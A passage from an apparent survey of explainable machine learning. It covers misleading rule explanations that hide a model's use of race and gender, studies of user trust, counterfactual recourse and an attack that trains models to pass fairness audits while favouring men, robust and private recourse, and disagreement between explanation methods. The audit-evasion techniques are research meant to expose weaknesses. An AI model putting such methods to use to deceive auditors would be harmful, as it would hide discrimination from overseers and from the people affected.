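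The researchers then used Lakkaraju's MUSE method, which writes two layers of if-then rules. The outer rule picks out a group of people and the inner rules give the decisions for that group. MUSE searches for the set of rules R with the highest weighted sum of five scores, one for fidelity and four for how easy the rules are to read. To produce misleading explanations, Lakkaraju and Bastani deleted every candidate rule that mentioned a prohibited feature and added a reward for including the wanted ones:

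maximise Σ λᵢ fᵢ(R) + λ₆ · (number of wanted features that appear in R)

The λs are the weights, and the sum runs over the five original scores.

The researchers built the black box with the same software, but made it use race and gender and ignore the two features the students wanted. For example, it classed African-American men who paid no rent as risky, while its rules for other defendants used neither rent nor gender. It predicted correctly for 83% of the defendants held back for testing. Because the black box was a set of readable rules, the researchers could show it to some of the students to test whether they would trust it once they knew how it worked.

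One of the misleading explanations sorted defendants by their current charge. It classified people charged with a felony as risky if they had previously missed a court date and been arrested at least once. Its predictions matched the black box's on 98.2% of test cases, although the black box did not use missed court dates.

### What the law students decided

Forty-one of the 47 students took part in the main test. Each saw one randomly chosen set of rules and its fidelity, and answered yes or no when asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

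| What the students saw | Agreement with the black box | Would trust it enough to deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The black box's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and both wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with both wanted features, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations matched the model almost equally well, so differences in fidelity can hardly account for the differences in trust. The students' written reasons also dealt mainly with whether the explanations mentioned race and gender. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model anyway.

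Lakkaraju and Bastani give no group sizes or significance tests. Each group probably had about ten people, since 9.1% is one person in eleven and the paper's claim that trust rose 9.8 times would fit eight people in nine. If those guesses are right, chance would produce a gap between groups that large only about once in a thousand tries. But the difference between 70% and 88% could be due to one or two students, so there is little evidence that adding the wanted features increased trust further.

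The students had also told the researchers beforehand which features a model should leave out, which may have made them look for race and gender. They were not judges, nobody's bail depended on their answers, and they couldn't ask for more information before answering. The other six students used MUSE to ask how the model treated defendants of different races or genders, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to show how well this works in general. This also depends on the explanation software giving accurate answers, which a company that wants to hide its model's bias would have no reason to allow.

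### Doctors, students and butterflies

The law students could not tell from the rules alone that an explanation was unfaithful. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023), which Lakkaraju co-wrote, examined what people do when they are shown a measure of faithfulness. The participants, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to recommend or reject image classifiers, all supposedly 97% accurate.

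For each image, the participants saw a map of the regions that had supposedly mattered to the classifier and a faithfulness score between 0 and 1, defined as the share of slightly altered inputs on which the explanation and the model gave the same or similar outputs. The researchers made up both. They drew the maps by hand to highlight either the part of the picture an expert would examine or an irrelevant part, and they set the scores either very high or very low, such as 0.95 or 0.05. Each participant saw all four combinations of map and score in each task and answered on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

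In one task, the classifier distinguished a collapsed lung from pneumonia on chest x-rays, which doctors can do and students generally can't. In another, it distinguished male from female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught only the students the difference, making them the experts on that task. As a check, they taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, and found no significant difference between the groups.

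| Average change in trust | Doctors, x-rays | Students, x-rays | Taught students, butterflies | Untaught doctors, butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant region instead of irrelevant, high score | 1.81 | 0.23 | 1.50 | −0.10 |
| Relevant region instead of irrelevant, low score | 1.11 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| High score instead of low, relevant region | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| High score instead of low, irrelevant region | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

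People who knew the subject judged a model mainly by whether the map fitted their knowledge, even when the score was very low and the map therefore revealed almost nothing about the model. One doctor judged by "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", which makes sense only if the map accurately shows where the model looked.

Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Of the four comparisons that test it, only the 0.80 for untaught doctors was statistically significant. The students' trust in the x-ray models hardly depended on either the map or the score.

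The paper's description of its statistics appears to contain two mistakes. It gives the significance threshold for 36 tests as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is about 0.0014, and the results it marks as significant fit 0.0014. It also says the analysis kept only laypeople who misclassified all four images. That would mean 18 of the 22 students got every x-ray wrong, though a person guessing between two answers would do so only one time in sixteen. The researchers more probably removed the few who got all four right.

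The study gave participants the score, so it doesn't show whether people can detect an unfaithful explanation themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues which suggests that they often can't. Its participants rated a language model's answers as equally trustworthy whether the explanations were unfaithful or genuine, at least when they saw one answer at a time. Even a reader who pays attention to a score like Han's could be deceived. LIME would probably score well on the two-rule classifier that Slack and colleagues built, because both the score and LIME rely on altered inputs.

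### Tests by other researchers

Both of the group's studies asked people what they would do. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of written reasoning, warns that self-reported trust may differ from how much people rely on a model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) measured both self-reported trust and reliance in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time; predicting that everybody would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

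The researchers showed 83 online participants the model's predictions for eight candidates and asked whether each candidate would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. Another also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw the statistics, charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All this information was true, but none of it revealed which features the model used.

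The participants who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also reported more trust than the group with the least information, where 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either other group. Nobody in any group fully identified the rule. The extra information had no significant effect on ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics. These results support the 2020 finding that an explanation can mislead by omission, and extend it to decisions about individual cases, though the cases were hypothetical. The effect on agreement was much smaller than the jump in trust among the law students, who saw rules that appeared to describe the whole model.

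Explanations can also make people more suspicious of a biased model. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people, mostly non-experts, a loan model that favoured men. They compared six kinds of display, including those of LIME and SHAP, all based on the same importance values. People who understood the model better tended to trust it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28), mainly because they noticed the bias. This fits the law students' rejection of a model when they saw race and gender in its rules. But when the researchers changed a display to make the bias harder to notice, trust rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, although the model was no fairer.

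In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the contrary with explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. They asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants who saw the unfaithful explanations followed the AI less often and tended towards their own intuitive choices. Many people have opinions about pop songs, so they may find it easier to disagree with a computer about a song than about a defendant's risk.

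Palod and colleagues paid participants 25 cents for each correct verdict on a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation supporting the answer accepted 75% of the right ones and about 58% of the wrong ones. Participants who saw an explanation with arguments on both sides judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. Each group had only 25 people, who judged eight answers each, so this difference could easily be chance.

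## Advice to rejected applicants: counterfactual explanations and recourse

An applicant rejected by a model wants to know how to get a different decision next time. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to the other decision, for example "the bank would have approved your loan if you had earned $20,000 more". Such an explanation offers the applicant recourse, a way to reverse the decision. Feature attributions don't offer recourse, because an applicant who learns that income lowered her score by 0.3 still doesn't know how much more she has to earn.

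### The smallest change that reverses the decision

Suppose a bank gives applicants half a point for every $1,000 of income and two points for every year in their present job, and lends to anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns $60,000 and has been in her job for five years has 30 + 10 = 40 points. She could get the missing ten by earning $20,000 more, staying in her job for another five years, or a combination of the two.

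To choose between these options, a recourse method needs a measure of effort. In a 2018 law review article, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell divided the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, which is roughly how far a typical applicant is from the median. If that is $20,000 for income and four years for time in the job, the $20,000 raise scores 20/20 = 1 and the five-year wait scores 5/4 = 1.25, so the method would recommend the raise.

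Most methods look for the changed record x′ that minimises

ℓ(f(x′), 1) + λ · c(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's present record, f is the model, and 1 is the favourable decision. The loss ℓ measures how far the model's output falls short of that decision, c is the cost of the change, and λ is the weight given to that cost. The search covers only changes a person could make, so it leaves out features such as race and sex. The cost only roughly approximates effort, since a $20,000 raise has the same cost for a nurse as for a banker.

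Many methods search by gradient descent. They start at the applicant's record and repeatedly take a small step in the direction that reduces the sum fastest, until no small step reduces it further. If the model is complicated, the search can stop at a distant counterfactual even though a closer one exists in another direction.

### A shortcut that the ordinary search misses

Auditors can use recourse to look for discrimination by checking whether rejected women need larger changes than rejected men. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed that a company could pass this check and still offer men recourse that required much smaller changes. Unlike the attack on LIME and SHAP, which Slack and Hilgard also led, this one didn't need a detector.

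The auditor calls the model fair if the average size of the change that recourse requires differs between rejected members of the protected group and other rejected people by no more than a tolerance τ. The company trains the model together with a small fixed change δ that it can make to a record. When the search starts at a man's real record, it finds a counterfactual about as far away as the ones it finds for women. If the company first adds δ to his record, the search starts from a slightly different place and finds a much closer counterfactual. In the loan example that Slack and colleagues give, δ includes changing a male applicant's age by half a year.

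The training has two stages. In the first, the company adjusts the model and δ together so that the model is accurate, δ is small, and rejected men receive a favourable output once δ is added to their records. In the second, it keeps δ fixed and continues to train the model, with penalties for any difference in the size of the changes recommended to men and women on unaltered records, and for large changes recommended to men after δ is added. This requires knowing how a change in the model's parameters would move the point where the search stops. Slack and colleagues calculate this from the fact that the slope of the search objective is zero there, so the company doesn't need the search method's internal code.

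They tested the attack on Communities and Crime, where the protected group was communities with a Black majority and the favourable outcome was a prediction of low violent crime, and on German Credit, where the protected group was women. They trained a separate neural network against each of four search methods. The costs on Communities and Crime were as follows:

| Search method | Majority-Black communities | Other communities | Other communities, after δ | Cost reduction |
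|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times |
| Wachter's method, changing fewer features | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times |
| Prototypes (stays close to typical records) | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE (proposes several counterfactuals) | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times |

The reduction was 20-fold in only one of the eight combinations of method and dataset, and between 1.8-fold and 4.5-fold in the other seven. The German Credit results range from 1.8 to 2.2, but for two of the four methods the printed averages don't match the printed gaps and ratios. An auditor might also have noticed the DiCE model, because even before the company added δ, it gave the other communities recourse that required 14% smaller changes. The manipulated models were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the unmodified ones.

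The change δ was not always small. In one German Credit model, the changes to the seven numerical features added up to 2.5 standard deviations. The main results don't show whether adding δ to women's records would give them the same easier route to approval.

Slack and colleagues tried three remedies against the attack, using Wachter's method on the Communities and Crime dataset. When the search started from a randomly shifted copy of the record, the cost reduction fell to 1.2 times, but the model's accuracy also fell, to 75%. The attack also weakened when the search could change fewer than the original 99 features, and when the network had a quarter as many parameters. The smaller network was also less accurate, at 72% compared with 80%.

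The company must know which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because public agencies often publish their tests. They didn't examine whether a model trained against one method also works against another method, or whether the attack works on decision trees.

### Advice that fails after the bank updates its model

An honest bank's advice can also fail. The applicant may need a year to get her raise, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. Suppose the threshold moves from 50 points to 53. If she followed the advice to reach 50, she now earns $80,000 and the bank rejects her again. Advice to reach 55 would still have worked, but she would have needed to earn $90,000, which is a raise of $30,000 instead of $20,000. If the threshold had stayed at 50, she wouldn't have needed the last $10,000.

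Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, studied what such updates do to existing recourse methods and found that they readily invalidate the advice. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, then proposed a method called ROAR, which prepares for the worst update within certain limits. It chooses the x″ that minimises

max over m of [ ℓ(f_m(x″), 1) ] + λ · c(x, x″)

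where m is a permitted change to the model's parameters and f_m is the model after that change. ROPE, the group's method for robust explanations, also prepares for a worst case, but there the data change and the model stays the same. ROAR alternates between two steps. It finds the permitted update that would do most damage to the current recommendation, then adjusts the recommendation to withstand that update.

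For a linear model, the safety margin can be calculated directly. If each weight can move by up to 0.1, the worst update lowers a record's score by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute values of its features. The recommended record has to clear the threshold by at least that much.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three pairs of datasets. One pair was German Credit before and after other researchers corrected coding errors in it. The second contained small business loans from different years, taken from about 2,100 Californian loans approved between 1989 and 2012. The third contained the records of 649 students at two Portuguese schools. The researchers produced recommendations for a model trained on the first dataset of each pair and checked them against a model trained on the second. For logistic regression, a simple linear model, they found:

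| | Still valid, Wachter's method | Still valid, ROAR | Cost, Wachter's method | Cost, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, corrected | 54% | 94% | 1.02 | 3.13 |
| Business loans, other years | 31% | 98% | 3.57 | 3.14 |
| Students, other school | 29% | 67% | 8.37 | 10.88 |

With a neural network, 72% to 97% of ROAR's recommendations remained valid, compared with 47% to 52% for Wachter's method, but following them took 1.3 to 3.3 times as much effort. On German Credit, they took three times as much effort, and only 78% worked even on the original network. Those failures probably occurred because ROAR analyses LIME's linear approximation of the network rather than the network itself.

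The researchers also proved an upper limit on the extra cost of robust advice, but it is very loose. At 95% confidence, one term in the limit is about 1.2 times the greatest distance between any two possible records. If cost is measured by the same distance, no recommendation could cost more than that greatest distance, even without the proof.

A bank could avoid the problem by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period. It would then bear the risk of lending to people whom its new model rejects. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) considers recourse as a contractual agreement, and argues that the recommendations must then also allow for uncertainty about the person's features. It shows that the recommendations requiring the least effort fail to allow for this uncertainty.

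### Advice that people follow imprecisely

A person who tries to follow advice rarely hits the target exactly. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an applicant who is told to earn $500 more and gets a raise of $505 or $499.95. The paper defines the invalidation rate as the probability that such small deviations make recourse fail. Its method, PROBE, lets the user set the highest invalidation rate she will accept.

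If the deviations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every feature, the invalidation rate of a recommendation x′ is approximately

1 − Φ( f(x′) / (σ · ‖∇f(x′)‖) )

Here f(x′) is how far the score is above the threshold, ‖∇f(x′)‖ is how steeply the score changes at that point, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula is exact for a linear model. In the bank example, suppose that people's deviations change their final scores with a standard deviation of two points. Half of the people who follow advice to reach exactly 50 then end up slightly below the threshold. Advice to reach 52 fails about 16% of the time, and advice to reach 54 fails about 2% of the time. An applicant who accepts a 35% risk of failure needs to aim for only 50.8.

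PROBE adds a penalty to the usual objective whenever the invalidation rate exceeds r. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it with r = 0.35 on census data, COMPAS and a set of credit records, using both logistic regression and neural networks. On average, 24% to 35% of the imprecise versions of PROBE's recommendations failed, compared with 43% to 50% for Wachter's method. PROBE's recommendations required changes 1.2 to 4.8 times as large as Wachter's.

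According to the paper's introduction, PROBE's recommendations are more robust and require smaller changes than those of ROAR and a similar method. The results for logistic regression don't support the claim about robustness. ROAR's recommendations practically never failed there, although they required changes 2.3 to 4.7 times as large as PROBE's. ROAR did badly with neural networks, where it found working recourse for only 6% of people in the credit data, while PROBE found it for everyone.

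The two methods also address different problems, since PROBE assumes that the model stays the same. The deviations in its tests were randomly generated, on the same scale for every feature, so they don't show how far real applicants miss their targets. That has to be estimated before choosing σ.

*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) finds that robust advice can also worsen existing disparities. It argues that such advice pushes people towards the parts of the data where favourable outcomes are most common, which tend to represent the majority. Someone from a minority might qualify in an unusual way that lies close to the model's decision boundary, and a robust method would steer her away from it.

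Other researchers have tried to improve the search for recommendations. In *From Search To Sampling*, Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi (2025) train a generative model jointly on three goals: recommendations should require little change, be realistic and be valid. They report better results than methods that learn these goals separately and balance them only when an applicant asks for advice.

### Privacy, deleted data and segregation

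Recourse can also affect people other than the applicant. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, examined whether someone who sees a person's record and the recommended change can tell if that record was in the model's training data. Being in the data may be sensitive, for instance if the training data are records of patients with a particular disease.

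Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training data, so people in that data may need a larger change to reach it. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a person was in the training data if the recommended change exceeds a threshold. In a stronger version, the attacker trains other models on similar data to estimate how large the change usually is for people outside the training data.

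On census and hospital data, these attacks hardly did better than guessing. They worked best on home-equity credit records, where the strongest attack rated a random member of the training data as more likely to be a member than a random outsider 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When set to wrongly flag 1% of outsiders, it identified 5% of members. But that result came from a recourse method that uses a generative model, and the recommended changes were smaller for members than for outsiders, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that the generative model tends to produce records close to its training data. On artificial data, the attacks worked best when there were many features and the model had fitted its training data too closely.

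Differential privacy, a technique that adds carefully measured randomness to a calculation, limits such attacks. It guarantees that one person's record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that an attacker's accuracy, averaged over members and outsiders, is then at most

1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε)) / 2

With ε = 0.1 that is about 55%, but with ε = 1 it is 82%. Small values of ε protect people well but can make the model less accurate and the recommendations harder to carry out.

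A related problem arises when people use their right under European law to have their data deleted. The bank may have to retrain its model without that data, which can invalidate its advice to others. In *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022) found that removing two training records could invalidate up to 95% of the recommendations from popular methods. They worked at the University of Tübingen and a Max Planck institute, not at Harvard.

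The Harvard group's remedy, proposed in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right to be Forgotten* (Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju, 2023), is to recommend the smallest change that would still get the applicant approved whichever k of the n training records were deleted. Retraining the model for every possible deletion is impractical, because with 1,000 records and two deletions there are 499,500 possible models. The method instead estimates how much removing each record would change the applicant's score, adds up the k most harmful effects, and requires the recommended change to raise the score enough to pass even after that total is subtracted.

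They proved that for linear models and some others, the extra change required of an applicant grows no faster than k/n, which is small when few people ask for deletion. This is consistent with the 95% figure because an ordinary counterfactual lies almost exactly on the boundary, so a tiny movement of the boundary can undo it, and a small margin can prevent that.

Recourse can also change the population a model is applied to. In *On the Impact of Algorithmic Recourse on Social Segregation*, Gao and Lakkaraju (2023) examine what happens when many people follow the recommendations, and warn that this can increase segregation between groups. For example, if the easiest way to qualify is a job in one trade for most women and in another for most men, following the advice will leave the two groups with less in common than before.

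### When a language model makes the decision

There is little research on recourse from decisions that language models make. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) proposes recourse for users of chat systems whose language a toxicity-scoring model has misjudged. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* as the first study of its kind. They consider a language model that judges a new case from a table of earlier cases and their outcomes in its prompt, without further training. They show that recourse is still well defined in this setting and that it approaches the solutions for conventional models as the number of examples grows. Their search method finds recommendations about as good as those from existing methods, with fewer queries to the model.

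Tabular data is the easy case for counterfactual explanations. If an applicant submits a letter, the smallest change that reverses the decision might be a different choice of words. She would then learn how to write a successful letter without learning how to become a better borrower.

Users can also ask a language model directly what would have changed its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on simplified versions of three tasks: predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. They obtained each model's prediction for every possible combination of features, so they knew where its decision changed. Then they asked each model for counterfactuals and submitted these to the same model in a fresh conversation.

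When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but its counterfactuals exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of 16% of the possible range on the income task and 50% on the heart disease task. When asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. With this instruction, the models found the smallest sufficient change only 15% of the time across all tasks.

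Mayne and colleagues checked whether the models' predictions were simply unstable. For one model, they reworded the income question in 50 ways, and 91% of the counterfactuals that had failed also failed under every rewording. The newest models they tested, o3 and GPT-4.1, are from early 2025, so current models may do better. But the larger and more capable models in the study had no clear advantage over the others.

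### When a language model explains the decision

In many systems, fixed rules make the decision and a language model only writes the explanation. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives an example based on American public housing rules. A family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in, either of which is enough for a refusal. Google's Gemma-4-12B wrote that the family's assets were too high. This was true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would reject it because of the home.

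Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites could reverse the decision, without the person having to request something else. A reason here is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are. A recourse-valid explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every reason. The housing explanation is not recourse-valid because it cites a fact from only one of the two reasons.

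The study tested 20 language models on 420 refusals from seven sets of rules, three for American public benefits and four for access to software systems. In six of the seven sets, citing one correct reason was almost never enough for recourse when several applied. Of the explanations that cited at least one true reason in full, 37% would have left the person refused again. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct was no better than chance at identifying the explanations that gave recourse, so an evaluator could rate a model as fully accurate and miss that its advice fails.

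Newer and larger models did much better. The commercial models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse in 92–99% of refusals that had several reasons. Four open models improved from 40–77% to 89–99% when they reasoned before answering. But when refusals had four or more independent reasons, the rate fell below 80% in six of the nine tests of commercial or reasoning models.

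These figures partly reflect the instructions. The standard instruction was to write two to four sentences for an audit log, not to advise an applicant. Open models that had room to improve did so when told to give every rule behind the refusal. But the measure is lenient, because an explanation passes if it cites the right facts, even if it doesn't say how to change them.

Arunkumar V recommends building explanations from the decision rules themselves and testing whether acting on those explanations works. However, some applicants could not qualify by changing anything reasonably within their control. Among possible applicants with several reasons for refusal, this was true of 45% for food assistance, 70% for student aid and 86% for public housing. The study counted every possible combination of circumstances equally, so the shares among real applicants may be quite different.

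## When explanation methods contradict each other

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction, hoping the results will agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that the results often conflict and that data scientists have no principled way to choose between them. The paper, which Lakkaraju co-wrote, named this the disagreement problem. Its final version appeared in 2024.

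### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues began by interviewing 25 data scientists for half an hour each. All worked for one of three American technology and financial companies and used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two of them (88%) said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers recruited them through the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists, so these figures describe heavy users of the tools rather than data scientists in general.

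Almost all the interviewees (96%) thought it pointless to compare importance values directly, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different kinds of number. They looked instead at which features ranked highest (84%), whether each one counted for or against the decision (76%), and the order of the top features (72%). They also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score (64%).

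One interviewee described two explanations of a model's decision to refuse a loan. The first listed bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal, and the second listed it as a point in the applicant's favour. The interviewee would have trusted the decision with the first explanation but not with the second.

### Six measures of agreement

The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring the sign when choosing the features:

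- Feature agreement is the share of the k features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement is the share that match in both position and sign.

Suppose two methods explain why a model rated a defendant as high risk, and k is 3. A plus sign means the feature raised the rating.

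| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prior offences (+) | Prior offences (+) |
| 2 | Age (−) | Race (+) |
| 3 | Race (+) | Length of stay in jail (−) |

Prior offences and race appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Each has the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is also 2/3. Only prior offences has the same position in both, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 1/3.

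The other two measures compare how the methods order a set of features that the user chooses. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If an auditor chooses prior offences, age and race, and method B ranks age fourth, the methods differ only on whether age or race ranks higher. Pairwise rank agreement is then 2/3 and the rank correlation is 0.5.

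The scores are hard to judge without knowing what chance would produce. Two random rankings of seven features share 71% of their top five on average, because each top five leaves out only two features. But they have the same feature at a given position only one time in seven.

### Results on tables, text and images

The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. For the methods that depend on sampling, they increased the number of samples until adding more made little difference, so the disagreements are not mainly random noise.

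The tabular datasets were a version of COMPAS with seven features and 4,937 defendants, and German Credit, which has 20 features. On COMPAS, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. With a neural network, rank correlations varied widely, and 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative correlation for at least some defendants. The disagreement was similar or weaker with logistic regression, a simpler model.

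For text, the researchers trained a neural network to sort news sentences into four topics and compared the 11 words each explanation method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but two random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02. The measure counts only words that both methods put in exactly the same position, so a word ranked third by one and fourth by the other adds nothing. By rank correlation, LIME scored 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods and KernelSHAP 0.2 to 0.4, so the rankings were clearly related. The researchers also tried a version of rank agreement that gives partial credit for nearby positions. It raises the score in the defendant example from 1/3 to 5/9, and it also showed more agreement on COMPAS.

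For images, the researchers explained a standard object classifier's predictions on 1,449 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. However, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked whole segments of each picture, such as an animal or the background, whereas the gradient-based methods ranked single pixels. A picture has few segments but many pixels, and neighbouring pixels probably matter about equally, so their exact order may mean little. The difference in correlation therefore doesn't show that LIME and KernelSHAP are more consistent in general.

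Disagreement was stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and stronger still on text. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because more features can be ordered in more ways. The seven features in COMPAS have 5,040 possible orders, and the 20 in German Credit have more than two billion billion. But when they added datasets with 54 and 128 features, they found no drastic change, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the largest one. They made this comparison with rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of features. The chance level of rank agreement, by contrast, falls from 1/7 on COMPAS to 1/20 on German Credit, which may account for some of the apparent effect.

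In *Understanding the Size of the Feature Importance Disagreement Problem in Real-World Data*, Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues proposed a way to separate the effects of different kinds of complexity on how much explanation methods disagree. They altered real datasets, including two from a database of Dutch general practitioners' records, and measured how the disagreement changed.

### How people chose between conflicting explanations

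Another 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, took part in an online study. Each saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS defendants, each pair from two different methods. In 68% of responses, they said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Everyone who compared the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients saw at least some disagreement, which fits the measurements.

The researchers write in the main text that they chose these examples to show various levels of agreement, but in the appendix they write that they picked the defendant for whom the two methods' rankings were most similar. If the appendix is right, the explanations for a typical defendant would conflict even more.

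When participants saw a disagreement, they chose neither explanation 38% of the time. Those who did choose favoured KernelSHAP, especially in industry. Most of their reasons had little to do with the model being explained. They said that SHAP suits tabular data or that they knew it better, and 86% of the reasons for choosing Integrated Gradients were that its paper was better. Others chose the explanation that matched their expectations, including one participant who preferred KernelSHAP "because it better aligns with my guess". Anyone who did that with the wolf classifier would have rejected the correct explanation, which pointed to the snow.

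Fourteen of the 25 participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them resolved the disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as using their favourite method or the one with the best software documentation. Five had no way of resolving them, and two used some measure of faithfulness. The paper's often-repeated figure of 86% refers to the 12 of these 14 people, not of all 25 participants, who used an arbitrary rule or had no way of resolving disagreements.

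If experts have no accepted rule for choosing between conflicting explanations, a company can pick whichever one suits it and defend the choice as reasonable. It can do the same with explanations meant for recourse. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) compared about 92,000 counterfactual explanations and found very high disagreement between the methods that produced them. Someone with access to several methods could include the features they wanted to mention and leave out others.

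### Correct answers to different questions

Correct explanations can conflict, as the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did in the first loan example. They can even rank the features in opposite orders. Take the bank that gives half a point for every $1,000 of income and two points for every year in the present job. An applicant with an income of $60,000 and five years in her job has 40 points. The gradient-based methods explain her score as follows:

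| | Income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero | 30 | 10 |

The plain gradient ranks her job first, because another year in it adds more points than another $1,000 of income. Integrated Gradients ranks income first, because it supplied 30 of her 40 points. The methods that agree here are the same ones that agreed on COMPAS, and the bank's rule is so simple that the disagreement can't be blamed on a method getting the rule wrong. The plain gradient's ranking also depends on the units. If the bank recorded income in tens of thousands of dollars, the slope for income would be 5 and income would come first.

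*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues on these grounds that disagreement is informative only between methods that use the same baseline, alter the input in the same way and treat missing features alike. The plain gradient and KernelSHAP calculate different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". Before drawing conclusions from a conflict, an analyst should check that both methods explain the same model output and divide the input into the same features. By that standard, many of the comparisons by Krishna and colleagues show only that the methods differ by design.

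But people who use explanations rarely treat them as answers to different questions. The data scientist with the bankrupt applicant wanted to know whether to trust the model, and a rejected applicant usually receives only one list of reasons. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a position paper, concludes that if methods measure different things, no single method can support a general claim about a model. It compares calling a model's explanations stable without naming the method to calling a result statistically significant without naming the test.

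A conflict between two explanations is harder to justify when both come from the same method. If LIME gives an applicant different reasons on Monday and Tuesday, although neither she nor the model has changed, the difference must come from LIME. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) calls such explanations unstable, and calls conflicting explanations from different methods incompatible.

Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that an explanation is right. Some of the classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to fool SHAP also fooled LIME, so both methods could fail to reveal that a classifier used race.

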